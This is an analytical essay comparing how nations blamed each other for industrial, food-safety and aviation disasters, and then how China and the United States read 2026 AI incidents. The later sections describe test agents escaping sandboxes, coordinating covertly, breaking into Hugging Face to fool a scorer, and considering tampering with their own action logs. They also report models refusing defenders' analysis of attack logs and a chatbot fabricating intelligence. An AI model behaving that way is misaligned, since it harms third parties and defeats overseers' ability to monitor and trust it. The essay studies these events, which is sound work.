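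Browning had good engineering reasons. Plants like these have a scrubber, which neutralizes escaping gas, and a flare, which burns it. In *It can't happen here!*, Jayaprakash quotes Browning's description of Institute at length and compares it with Bhopal.

| | Institute | Bhopal |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the stored MIC | Always below 5°C, by Browning's account | About 15 to 40°C |
| Scrubber's capacity | 60,000 pounds an hour | 21,000 pounds an hour, and not running that night |
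| Flare | Ready for use | Out of service for a month |

These differences help explain why so much gas escaped. But Carbide had overall control of both plants, so the differences were not simply between India and America. Jayaprakash, writing for a campaign on behalf of the victims, takes them as proof of a double standard.

Carbide had also dismissed a warning from its plant in Institute, West Virginia, as irrelevant to Bhopal. In September 1984, three months before the disaster, an internal safety assessment had warned that a runaway reaction could burst the MIC tanks at Institute. Managers changed a procedure there but did not tell the Bhopal plant. Browning said the main flaw was a cooling system that could leak water into the tanks, which Bhopal did not use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide Denies W. Virginia Plant Is a Threat*. He was right about the cooling system, but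 water got into the Bhopal tank another way. If managers in India had read the assessment, they might have thought harder about what would happen if water entered a tank.

#### The leak at Institute

Carbide spent about $5 million on the MIC unit at Institute and restarted it in May 1985. On 11 August another part of the plant leaked. Coppock's *Communicating Corporate Disaster* describes how workers had been using an old reactor to store aldicarb oxime, a pesticide ingredient, dissolved in a solvent, without knowing that steam was flowing into the jacket around it. The solvent boiled off over several days, and when the temperature reached about 300°F (150°C), the aldicarb oxime began to decompose and gave off more heat. About 3,800 pounds of chemicals escaped. Hospitals treated 134 people and admitted 28, but nobody died.

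In this accident, as at Bhopal, a reaction ran away while safety equipment was out of action. At Institute, workers had repeatedly shut off high-pressure alarms, a high-temperature alarm was out of service, and nobody had fixed a broken level indicator, according to a New York Times report that Jones quotes. The operators thought the tank was empty, so they never called up its readings on their computer.

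The two accidents also differed greatly. The Bhopal leak released more than 20 times as much material as the one at Institute, and Carbide rated MIC as about ten times as toxic as aldicarb oxime. The eruption at Institute lasted only minutes.

Some of Carbide's precautions after Bhopal contributed to the accident or made the response worse. The company had moved production of aldicarb, the finished pesticide, to Institute that May so that it would no longer have to ship MIC to Georgia. It had also bought a computer system to predict where a gas cloud would drift, but at the time of the leak the system covered only three chemicals, and not aldicarb oxime. The shift supervisor entered MIC, and the computer wrongly predicted that the cloud would stay inside the plant. Federal inspectors had also concentrated on MIC, and the safety director of a union at the plant complained that they had treated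 the MIC unit differently from everything else. The company and the inspectors had both drawn too narrow a lesson from Bhopal by focusing on the danger of MIC.

Events never disproved Browning's exact claim. The plant's history in the National Research Council's *Industrial Production and Use of MIC at Bayer CropScience* (2012) records no MIC disaster there before production ended for good in 2011. But the plant sometimes came close to one. In 1993, under a later owner, an explosion and fire killed a worker, and the president of the college next door complained that a tank holding 30,000 pounds of MIC stood within 250 feet.

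The Institute release, however, weakened the reassurance that Americans took from such claims. An anonymous Carbide engineer, quoted by Jones, had believed that no chemical company would make such mistakes in the United States. "The Institute release killed that belief", the engineer said. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then inspected five of the plant's 18 units and alleged 221 violations. *Statement by the U.S. Department of Labor Secretary William E. Brock* (1986) announced a proposed penalty of $1,377,700, the largest in the agency's history, and described "a situation characterized by complacency". The plant had required workers to sniff for leaks of phosgene, a deadly gas.

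Carbide replied that most of the charges involved paperwork, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fines against Union Carbide may signal tougher Reagan policy*. Of the charges, 129 did concern records of injuries and illnesses, but 72 were for what OSHA called serious violations, including poor leak detection and badly chosen valves. The company eventually paid $408,500 to settle these charges and others at a second West Virginia plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide to Pay $408,500 Fine to Settle Health, Safety Violations* (1987).

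Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. The law requires communities to plan for chemical emergencies, and companies to disclose which hazardous substances they keep and release. The National Research Council attributes the law to both accidents. In 1990 Congress also told OSHA to write rules for managing hazardous chemical processes, including maintenance, training and changes to equipment, and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents.

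It is hard to say what Congress would have done after Bhopal alone, because only eight months separated the two accidents. Jones gives one piece of evidence that the American leak changed priorities. By 1980 an industry research group had concluded that emergency relief systems, the valves and pipes that let pressure out of a tank, needed to be two to ten times larger. By his account, their size became a major issue only after the Institute leak, although Bhopal had already shown the danger of an overwhelmed safety system.

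### Mad cow disease in Germany

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle and spreads mainly through feed made from the remains of infected animals. British scientists identified it in 1986, and Britain had more than 180,000 cases, far more than any other country. In 1996 the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal human form of the disease from infected cattle.

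Germany said it was free of BSE. The Irish Times' *Germany calls for meal ban after its first BSE find* noted that the country had recorded six cases, but all in cattle born abroad. Down To Earth's *Madness again* describes an earlier scare over a sick cow in North Rhine-Westphalia. Officials believed that its mother had been born in Britain, although they did not know where she was. The federal government said the case showed that cows could pass BSE to their calves. That explanation traced the disease to Britain even though the sick cow lived on a German farm.

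The German claim had some support. Germany had banned imports of older British cattle in 1990 and had found no case in a cow born in Germany. But it had tested few cattle, so the lack of cases was weak evidence. The ban also did nothing about infected animals or feed that had already arrived.

In 2000 a scientific committee advising the European Union tried to estimate the risk of BSE in different countries without relying on reported cases. The European Commission's *Report on the assessment of the Geographical BSE-risk of Germany* (2000) defines this risk as the likelihood that at least one animal in a country is infected. The committee considered how much possibly infected feed and livestock a country had imported, and whether its own feed industry would then have spread the disease or stopped it. It concluded that BSE was probably present but undetected in Germany, Italy and Spain, and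 unlikely but not ruled out in Austria, Finland and Sweden, according to CORDIS's *Scientists report on geographical risk of BSE*.

Within months, on 26 November 2000, German authorities confirmed BSE in a cow born in Germany in 1996. Spain had found its first case a few days earlier, and Italy found one in a home-bred cow in January 2001. Austria and Finland followed by the end of 2001 and Sweden in 2006, though Sweden's case was a rare type that may arise spontaneously.

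The EU health commissioner, David Byrne, said Germany had been complacent in thinking itself immune to mad cow disease. ABC News' *Mad Cow Panic Spreads to Germany* (2000) reported that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder denied the government had ignored the threat. German meat sales fell by half, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Mad cows in Germany* (2000), and the ministers for health and agriculture resigned in January 2001. Once Germany began testing cattle systematically, recorded cases rose from seven in 2000 to 125 in 2001.

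German officials were still right that their problem was much smaller than Britain's. Germany found hundreds of infected cattle, not tens of thousands, and has had no human cases, according to Deutschlandmuseum. But a country with less BSE also needs to test its cattle and keep risky tissue out of food, and Germany had been slow to do both because officials thought it had no BSE at all.

#### Australia and New Zealand

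In 2000 the committee assessed several countries outside Europe by the same method, described in the European Commission's *The Assessment of the Geographical Risk of Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*. It put Australia and New Zealand in the lowest of four risk categories. Like Germany, both had said that BSE was other countries' problem, and neither has ever reported a case.

They had a better argument than Germany did. Their cattle ate mostly grass, and they had imported very little that could carry the infection. Both differences affect how BSE spreads, and outsiders could check them against trade records without waiting for a case to appear. When the same outsiders checked Germany, they warned that its claim was probably false. So the German government had a fair test of its claim available before November 2000, and had already failed it.

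### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157.

Americans could not call the Boeing 737 MAX a foreign technology, because Boeing had designed and built it and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it. Its defenders could only distinguish between the people who used it, so they focused on Indonesian and Ethiopian pilots and Lion Air's mechanics.

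In both crashes, software called MCAS pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the MAX handle like older 737s. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to lower it. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a continuing false reading from that sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Pilots could stop it by flipping two switches that cut power to the tail's motor, and then adjust the tail by turning a wheel by hand. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and pilots in the United States did not know about it either.

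#### Would better pilots have saved the aircraft?

The case against the pilots and mechanics was serious. The same Lion Air aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the evening before, and a different crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the switches and landed safely. Lion Air then let it fly again without fixing the fault. In the Ethiopian crash, the crew left the engines at takeoff power, and the aircraft flew so fast that the wheel became very hard to turn. The pilot and journalist William Langewiesche argued in the New York Times Magazine that both crews had failed at basic airmanship. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, told a hearing in May 2019 that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

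The evidence on the other side is stronger. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS error in about four seconds. Its own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The Ethiopian pilots did flip the switches, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. When they could not move the wheel, they turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

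Even the maintenance errors were partly American, since Indonesian investigators found that a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the sensor that Lion Air installed. Lion Air also considered simulator training for its MAX pilots in 2017, but Boeing persuaded the airline that the pilots did not need any.

Investigators for the House committee's Democratic majority put most of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. According to JURIST's *US House report faults Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX failures* (2020), their preliminary findings were that MCAS received less scrutiny because Boeing had not classified it as critical to safety, and that Boeing had withheld important information about it from the FAA and pilots. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, reported that their final conclusions also included deception by the company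 and significant errors in government oversight.

The pilots' actions remain in dispute. In 2022 Ethiopian investigators attributed the second crash to MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. Each agency emphasized the failures in the other country.

Both could be right about the failures they emphasized. Even if a highly skilled crew could have landed the aircraft, it was not necessarily safe. Boeing sold it to airlines worldwide, and the FAA had to judge whether ordinary pilots could fly it. An American airline could reasonably have said that its training lowered the risk, but it could not have known by how much, because its pilots had never practiced for this failure.

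Both crashes happened abroad, but that proves little about pilots. American airlines operated about a fifth of the 737 MAXs then in service, so if every plane had been equally likely to crash, the chance that both crashes would involve foreign airlines was about two in three.

#### Who grounded it first

| Date in March 2019 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 11 | China grounds the MAX, followed by Indonesia. The FAA tells airlines it is still airworthy. |
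| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the whole European Union suspend flights. The FAA finds no basis for grounding it. |
| 13 | Canada grounds it, and the United States follows a few hours later. |

The United States was the last major aviation power to act, although it knew the most about the aircraft. The FAA said it was waiting for data. When it acted, it cited evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking that linked the two flights. Requiring such evidence was defensible, since on 11 March nobody outside the investigation could show that the crashes had the same cause. China may have had motives besides safety, because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner.

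But in December 2018, before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had warned pilots after the Lion Air crash and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The Ethiopian crash came before the new software was ready.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they showed the nose was too high. The FAA also required all pilots to train in a simulator before flying the plane, including American pilots, who had supposedly been able to cope without that training.

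## How have China and the United States read each other's AI incidents so far?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face. Both companies are American. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions on computers by itself to reach a goal. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was small, so the break-in was more like the 1977 near miss at Davis-Besse than like Chernobyl. But it gave China an opportunity to call this an American accident, as Western officials had called Chernobyl a Soviet one. Some Chinese commentators did so, while others declined to. Americans had been warning of a Chinese AI disaster since at least 2023.

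### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a large online library where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The company had loosened its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from one another and from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the sandboxes shared an internal store from which agents could install software, and that the agents found ways to leave each other messages in the store and to reach the internet through it.

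| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file. |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the store. |
| 4–8 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store. OpenAI's security team rebuilds it, which also wipes the messages, and testing resumes. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board in the rebuilt store. |
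| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, break in and run commands on dozens of servers. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19–21 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It connects them to Hugging Face and says so publicly. |

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the July crash about six weeks later did not know about the board or what it meant. Operators at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also never received earlier warnings, but those came from other plants, while OpenAI's came from inside the company.

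OpenAI let three outsiders investigate why the agents behaved as they did. Two were employees of METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

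The agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually ones OpenAI had unintentionally given an impossible task. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving anything. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, although early news reports had said they wanted to steal the answers. OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved any score.

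The reasoning the agents wrote as they worked shows that many of them considered the attack outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" before returning to its goal. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent soon joined in. At least a fifth of the agents studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the aim was always to trick the scorer, not to hide anything from people.

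The investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of 7 July, and did not check the company's plans for preventing a repeat. OpenAI could delete any non-public information from their report, although they wrote that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They took no payment from OpenAI, and it gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts, which was much more help than Steinberg's commission got from the RBMK's designers.

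Some of the causes were OpenAI's own. It had connected its sandboxes to a shared store, set impossible tasks and gone days without noticing what its agents were doing. Stephen Casper of Harvard said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the test did not seem well isolated or well monitored. A developer elsewhere could truthfully say that it runs its tests more carefully.

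But agents that cheat on tests are common. OpenAI calls this reward hacking and notes that it occurs in current leading models generally. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the American developer Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had also escaped its sandbox and reached the internet. Before dismissing the July incident, a developer would therefore need to check whether its own agents cheat, as well as whether its sandboxes are better.

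### Did a Chinese model stop the attack?

Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Claude models. The models refused because records of an attack are full of malicious commands, and their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers.

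Journalists in both countries presented Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as a rescue. China's state news agency, Xinhua, wrote that the model had "saved the day". Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) wrote much the same in the Global Times, in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, but their headline borrowed its wording from Reuters. The American analyst Sherman (2026) wrote in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to "detect and respond to the breach."

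Hugging Face's own monitoring, not GLM-5.2, detected the breach, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It is a little less clear whether the model helped stop the attack. Yacine Jernite, who leads machine learning at Hugging Face, told CNBC that the company used it to analyze the attack and was "able to contain it very quickly using this model." But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both August reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defense in real time, and ChinaTalk concluded that Hugging Face had mostly used the model to investigate afterward.

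The timing supports that conclusion. Activity on the agents' board peaked on 11 July. By the next morning many agents had reached the end of their test runs, including every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and the others had learned little about the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face then dropped sharply, apparently largely because OpenAI's tests were finishing. Jernite may still be right in a narrower sense, because a company that reads its records quickly knows sooner which passwords to change and which servers to rebuild.

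Americans drew a real lesson from the refusals as readily as the Chinese did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that the Trump administration had required companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before release. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the American chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it too had an interest in drawing that lesson.

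### What Chinese commentators said

Chen Jing, vice president of a technology and strategy institute, told Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper known for its nationalism, that the incident had exposed "structural flaws in the US' closed approach to AI development". Chen was talking about the safeguards that had blocked Hugging Face's investigators. The phrase sounds like a relevance defense, which would attribute the accident to how Americans build AI, but Chen did not claim that closed development had caused the break-in. Opening up OpenAI's models would have given defenders another tool but would not have kept the agents in their sandboxes. In the same article, Liu Dian of Fudan University said that cooperation between the two countries was far more necessary than confrontation.

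On Weibo, a Chinese social network, state-led accounts promoted hashtags that ChinaTalk translates as "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". Anquan Neican, a cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models were better than American ones at cyber defense. One company's use of one model after an attack is weak evidence for that, especially since the American models had refused to answer rather than answered badly. ChinaTalk cautions that the government may not have ordered these campaigns, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

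Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, treated the danger as general. Its report of 29 August drew heavily on the accounts by OpenAI and the outside investigators, which had both also appeared in Chinese. It repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as a warning to the world and said that AI safety researchers everywhere now had to work out how to stop groups of agents from multiplying a risk. The newspaper also interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under the industry ministry. Huang advised treating every agent as a potential insider threat and restricting its privileges, which would apply to Chinese agents as well as American ones.

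Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 (ChinaTalk spells his name Hongwei), rejected the patriotic reading. He said that the biggest lesson for China's AI industry was "not simply that domestic models beat American ones." He worried about agents' persistence, because a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, while an agent can fail ten thousand times and succeed on the last attempt. He wanted Chinese companies to set strict limits on what agents can reach, cut them off automatically when they behave strangely, and disclose incidents more rigorously. He also said that companies would need a dedicated security agent to watch the others, a recommendation in which he has a commercial interest, since he sells security software.

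#### The "American disease"

The strongest attack on national character came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under China Central Television that people regard as an authoritative guide to Beijing's views. On 30 August it published a long essay on Anthropic and American AI politics. According to ChinaTalk, the essay argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other technology leaders combined a belief in superintelligence with talk of democracy to justify deciding humanity's future from Silicon Valley. It called this combination an "American disease" and "a monster bred by the American path".

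This resembles Kurokawa's cultural explanation of Fukushima, except that it came from a rival. It has the same weakness, because what American executives believe does not explain why an agent with an impossible task looks for a way to cheat. A Chinese company that trains agents to keep trying could get the same result without sharing those beliefs.

The essay was mainly about who gets to define safety. Its author complained that the United States had labeled cheaper and more open Chinese models "safety threats", and that if an American company wrote the rules, its competitors would always count as unsafe. The author proposed a scientific definition that both countries could accept. The essay blamed America's AI politics on America but left open the possibility that both countries share some dangers.

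### What Chinese officials and executives said

In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI "secure and controllable", according to a summary in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). He spoke four days before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so he was not responding to that admission.

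The Foreign Ministry's best-known remark on AI danger that autumn answered a reporter's question about Elon Musk and others, and was not about the break-in either. Musk and the others had called on companies to slow down the most advanced AI and had said that a Chinese lead could threaten American national security. On 14 September the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives", confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部：散播各种威胁叙事只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026). He was at least partly rejecting the claim that China is the danger, though out of context the remark sounds like a dismissal of AI risk. It is probably the comment that has circulated in English as a complaint about "fearmongering".

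Eric Xu, one of the rotating chairmen of the Chinese technology company Huawei, said that China was too far behind to feel such risks. This reason for calm is a relevance defense based on ability instead of nationality, and it involves no criticism of Americans. It has some merit, since a model that cannot find new security flaws cannot use them to break into a company. But it works only until China catches up. OpenAI wrote in August that many other models, including open ones, would soon have abilities comparable to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

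Being behind can also make a government more worried. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that some Chinese officials were privately discussing forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a Georgetown professor who once worked at the US National Security Council, told the newspaper that the Chinese "realize there is a gap in capability that may play to our strengths". He found them more interested in talking about AI than about nuclear weapons or missile defense. Xu and Medeiros were both discussing this gap, but Xu was thinking about accidents with China's own models and Medeiros about what American models might do to China.

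Official Chinese documents give less support to the idea that losing control of AI is an American problem. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of guidelines from a national standards committee, is now in its third version. The second version, published in September 2025, already listed loss of human control among the risks that Chinese developers should prepare for. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI. It warned that the most advanced models were showing signs of slipping out of human control and that runaway improvement in AI might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said he had not seen stronger language about such risks in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

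Its Soviet counterpart, Kommunist, had carried no such warning about reactors after Three Mile Island. The essay was not binding, though, and ChinaTalk thought in late summer that Beijing understood the threat but did not yet feel much urgency. It cited Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argued that China would have to see AI safety as a domestic priority before acting seriously, as it had to with climate change.

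### How the incident looked inside the United States

In August, OpenAI accepted that the incident was a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Few nuclear companies have been as frank about their own accidents. One of the three outside investigators also wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

The company had been more defensive at first. In a July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) stressed that "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." It described the pre-release model as a research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted. This resembles a relevance defense, except that it distinguishes between one company's models instead of between countries. The August report made that distinction less reassuring, because it showed that although the prototype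 had led the attack, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, had reproduced one of the exploits and copied private data from Hugging Face.

OpenAI's full technical report, published in August, also has a section headed "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". OpenAI could reasonably mean that it had taken precautions, but "secure" is an odd description of an environment that the agents got out of. The heading resembles the American Nuclear Society's suggestion that Fukushima could count as a success.

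Many people online refused to see the break-in as a warning. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, collected replies to his posts on Bluesky, an American social network whose users are not all American. One user called the break-in "basically a marketing pitch". Another argued that software has no intentions, so the only intent came from the person who wrote the instructions. A third said the model was not sentient and had learned from hacker stories.

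The marketing theory is hard to believe, since OpenAI's agents had attacked a business partner and the company did not notice for days. The second and third arguments may well be correct about what AI is, but they have little bearing on whether it is safe, because an agent can break into a server without having a mind. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, thought these arguments all let people stop thinking about the problem.

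Some experts were cautious for better reasons. Alan Woodward, a British cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not "gone rogue", because somebody had asked it to do something and it had cheated to do it. His argument is close to an interpretive defense. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety company Apollo Research, replied in effect that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Joshua Saxe, an American who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing itself "totally normal" but expected people to look back on the incident as an inflection point. If the testing was normal, other developers probably run similar tests, which makes the incident more relevant to them.

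Some politicians in Washington took the incident seriously. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a temporary halt to advanced AI development. The Americans who played the incident down seldom mentioned China, since there was no foreign developer to blame.

### American views of Chinese AI

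Three years earlier, two American researchers had already argued that China was unusually likely to cause an AI disaster. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opened their 2023 essay *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* by recalling Chernobyl. They attributed the danger to China's lax attitude to technological risk, its government's ambition and its record of mishandling crises.

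The comparison is partly sound, because Soviet secrecy kept Chernobyl's operators from learning about flaws that the designers knew, and a government that punishes bad news could do the same with AI. But Drexel and Kelley were making a prediction, and the best-documented break-in by AI agents so far happened at an American company that was racing other American companies. This does not refute them, since a Chinese developer might have kept a similar incident quiet. A count of published incidents will therefore make the more open country look worse.

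American officials have also tested Chinese models directly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their work as those built on the American models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The center later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones.

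The DeepSeek results are better evidence than claims about national character because the model is open-weight, so skeptics can repeat the tests. The department that ran them also promotes American industry, which is a reason to repeat them. The tests measured how easily other people can misuse or hijack a model, not whether agents would attack a third party unprompted, as OpenAI's did. A country whose models do well on these tests could still have an accident like the one in July.

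Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, combined the two kinds of danger. In late July Platformer joked that only closed models were breaking out of their sandboxes, and added, "As far as we know…". Kimi K3 has also breached a test environment, so the caution was wise, and neither country can now say that only the other's models do this.

One real difference between the two models favors the Americans. OpenAI could switch off and lock away the prototype that led the attack. Moonshot has released Kimi K3's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and nobody can recall every downloaded copy. Nvidia conceded in its letter defending open models that this is true of such models in general. But this is a difference between open and closed models, and American companies release open models too.

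#### The copying charges

Most official American criticism of Chinese AI in 2026 concerned theft, not accidents. In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to help build Kimi K3. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints about Chinese companies. The complaints concerned distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would look into the accusations and consider sanctions.

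China's commerce ministry responded that such actions "lack factual basis and legal support" and threatened "all necessary measures" in return. According to CCTV's *外交部：希望美方不要对中国进行不实指责和抹黑* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning in September attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation and asked the United States to stop making false accusations.

Americans were divided as well. In its letter, which OpenAI and Google later signed, Nvidia called distillation a common technique and warned policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, mocked Anthropic for training on the world's writing without permission and then complaining when a competitor trained on output it had bought from Anthropic. According to Platformer, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had sued, partly because it is unclear what legal rights they have over their models'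 answers.

The charges make it harder for those who believe them to argue that Chinese AI is fundamentally different. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, the two models share some behavior, possibly including flaws. After an accident with Kimi K3, an American official who believed the charge would have reason to ask whether Fable could do the same. A Chinese official who denied it could more easily treat an American accident as irrelevant. However, distillation doesn't necessarily pass on the original developer's safeguards, so an American could still argue that Kimi K3 was more dangerous.

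### The Chinese ship

The two governments came closer to real harm in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN exclusive, made the incident public on 18 September. An intelligence report had circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

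*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes how the mistake happened. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format made it look more reliable than it was.

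Four people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN anonymously. One said it "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what would have happened next. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

The US government did not explain the episode publicly. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not reply to CNN's questions. People checked the report and stopped the operation, but they did so very late. A defender of the military could still say that the system worked. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" force, partly by turning raw intelligence into usable information faster.

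The Chinese government seems to have left the matter to state media. Yangcheng Evening News' *最新爆料！美军险因AI军情报告冲上中国船只* (2026) republished a short item from state television that carried a hashtag saying AI had nearly fooled the US military. The item blamed a chatbot's false judgment and did not elaborate.

Although a Chinese ship had been the target, the Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted two experts who drew a general lesson. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that using AI to speed up intelligence work becomes risky when speed takes precedence over checking. He cited Washington's "strategic anxiety" about China as a reason for the two countries to set up safeguards together, which he thought they could do without sharing algorithms or secret data. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the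 Chinese AI company SenseTime, pointed out that all large AI models remain prone to making things up.

The timing may explain some of this restraint. The article appeared on 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to the United States. By 26 September, as the visit ended, the Foreign Ministry had said it respected the American term "superintelligence" and would look for common ground, according to CRI's *외교부 대변인, 인공지능 문제 관련 기자 질문에 답변* (2026), a Korean-language report from Chinese state radio. Two days later, Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep communicating with the United States about AI, according to CGTN's *China says it is willing to maintain communication with US on AI* (2026).

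In the United States the episode drew less attention than the break-in at Hugging Face. Writing in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) complained in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that politicians and the technology industry were absorbed in imaginary disasters with rogue AI while ignoring one that nearly happened under direct human supervision. He was too quick to call the rogue AI disasters imaginary, since he also described the break-ins that had prompted the fear. But he was right that the ship incident didn't require a rogue AI. One analyst trusted a wrong answer, and according to CNN the American military and intelligence agencies still had no single standard for checking AI output.

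## Would a foreign AI disaster be put down to the rival's recklessness?

Each government would probably blame the other's recklessness for a foreign AI disaster, at least in the first few weeks. The July break-in and the episode with the Chinese ship hurt nobody, so neither government has yet had to comment on a deadly AI accident caused by the other country. But officials on both sides have already made most of the arguments they would need.

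### One disaster, two laboratories

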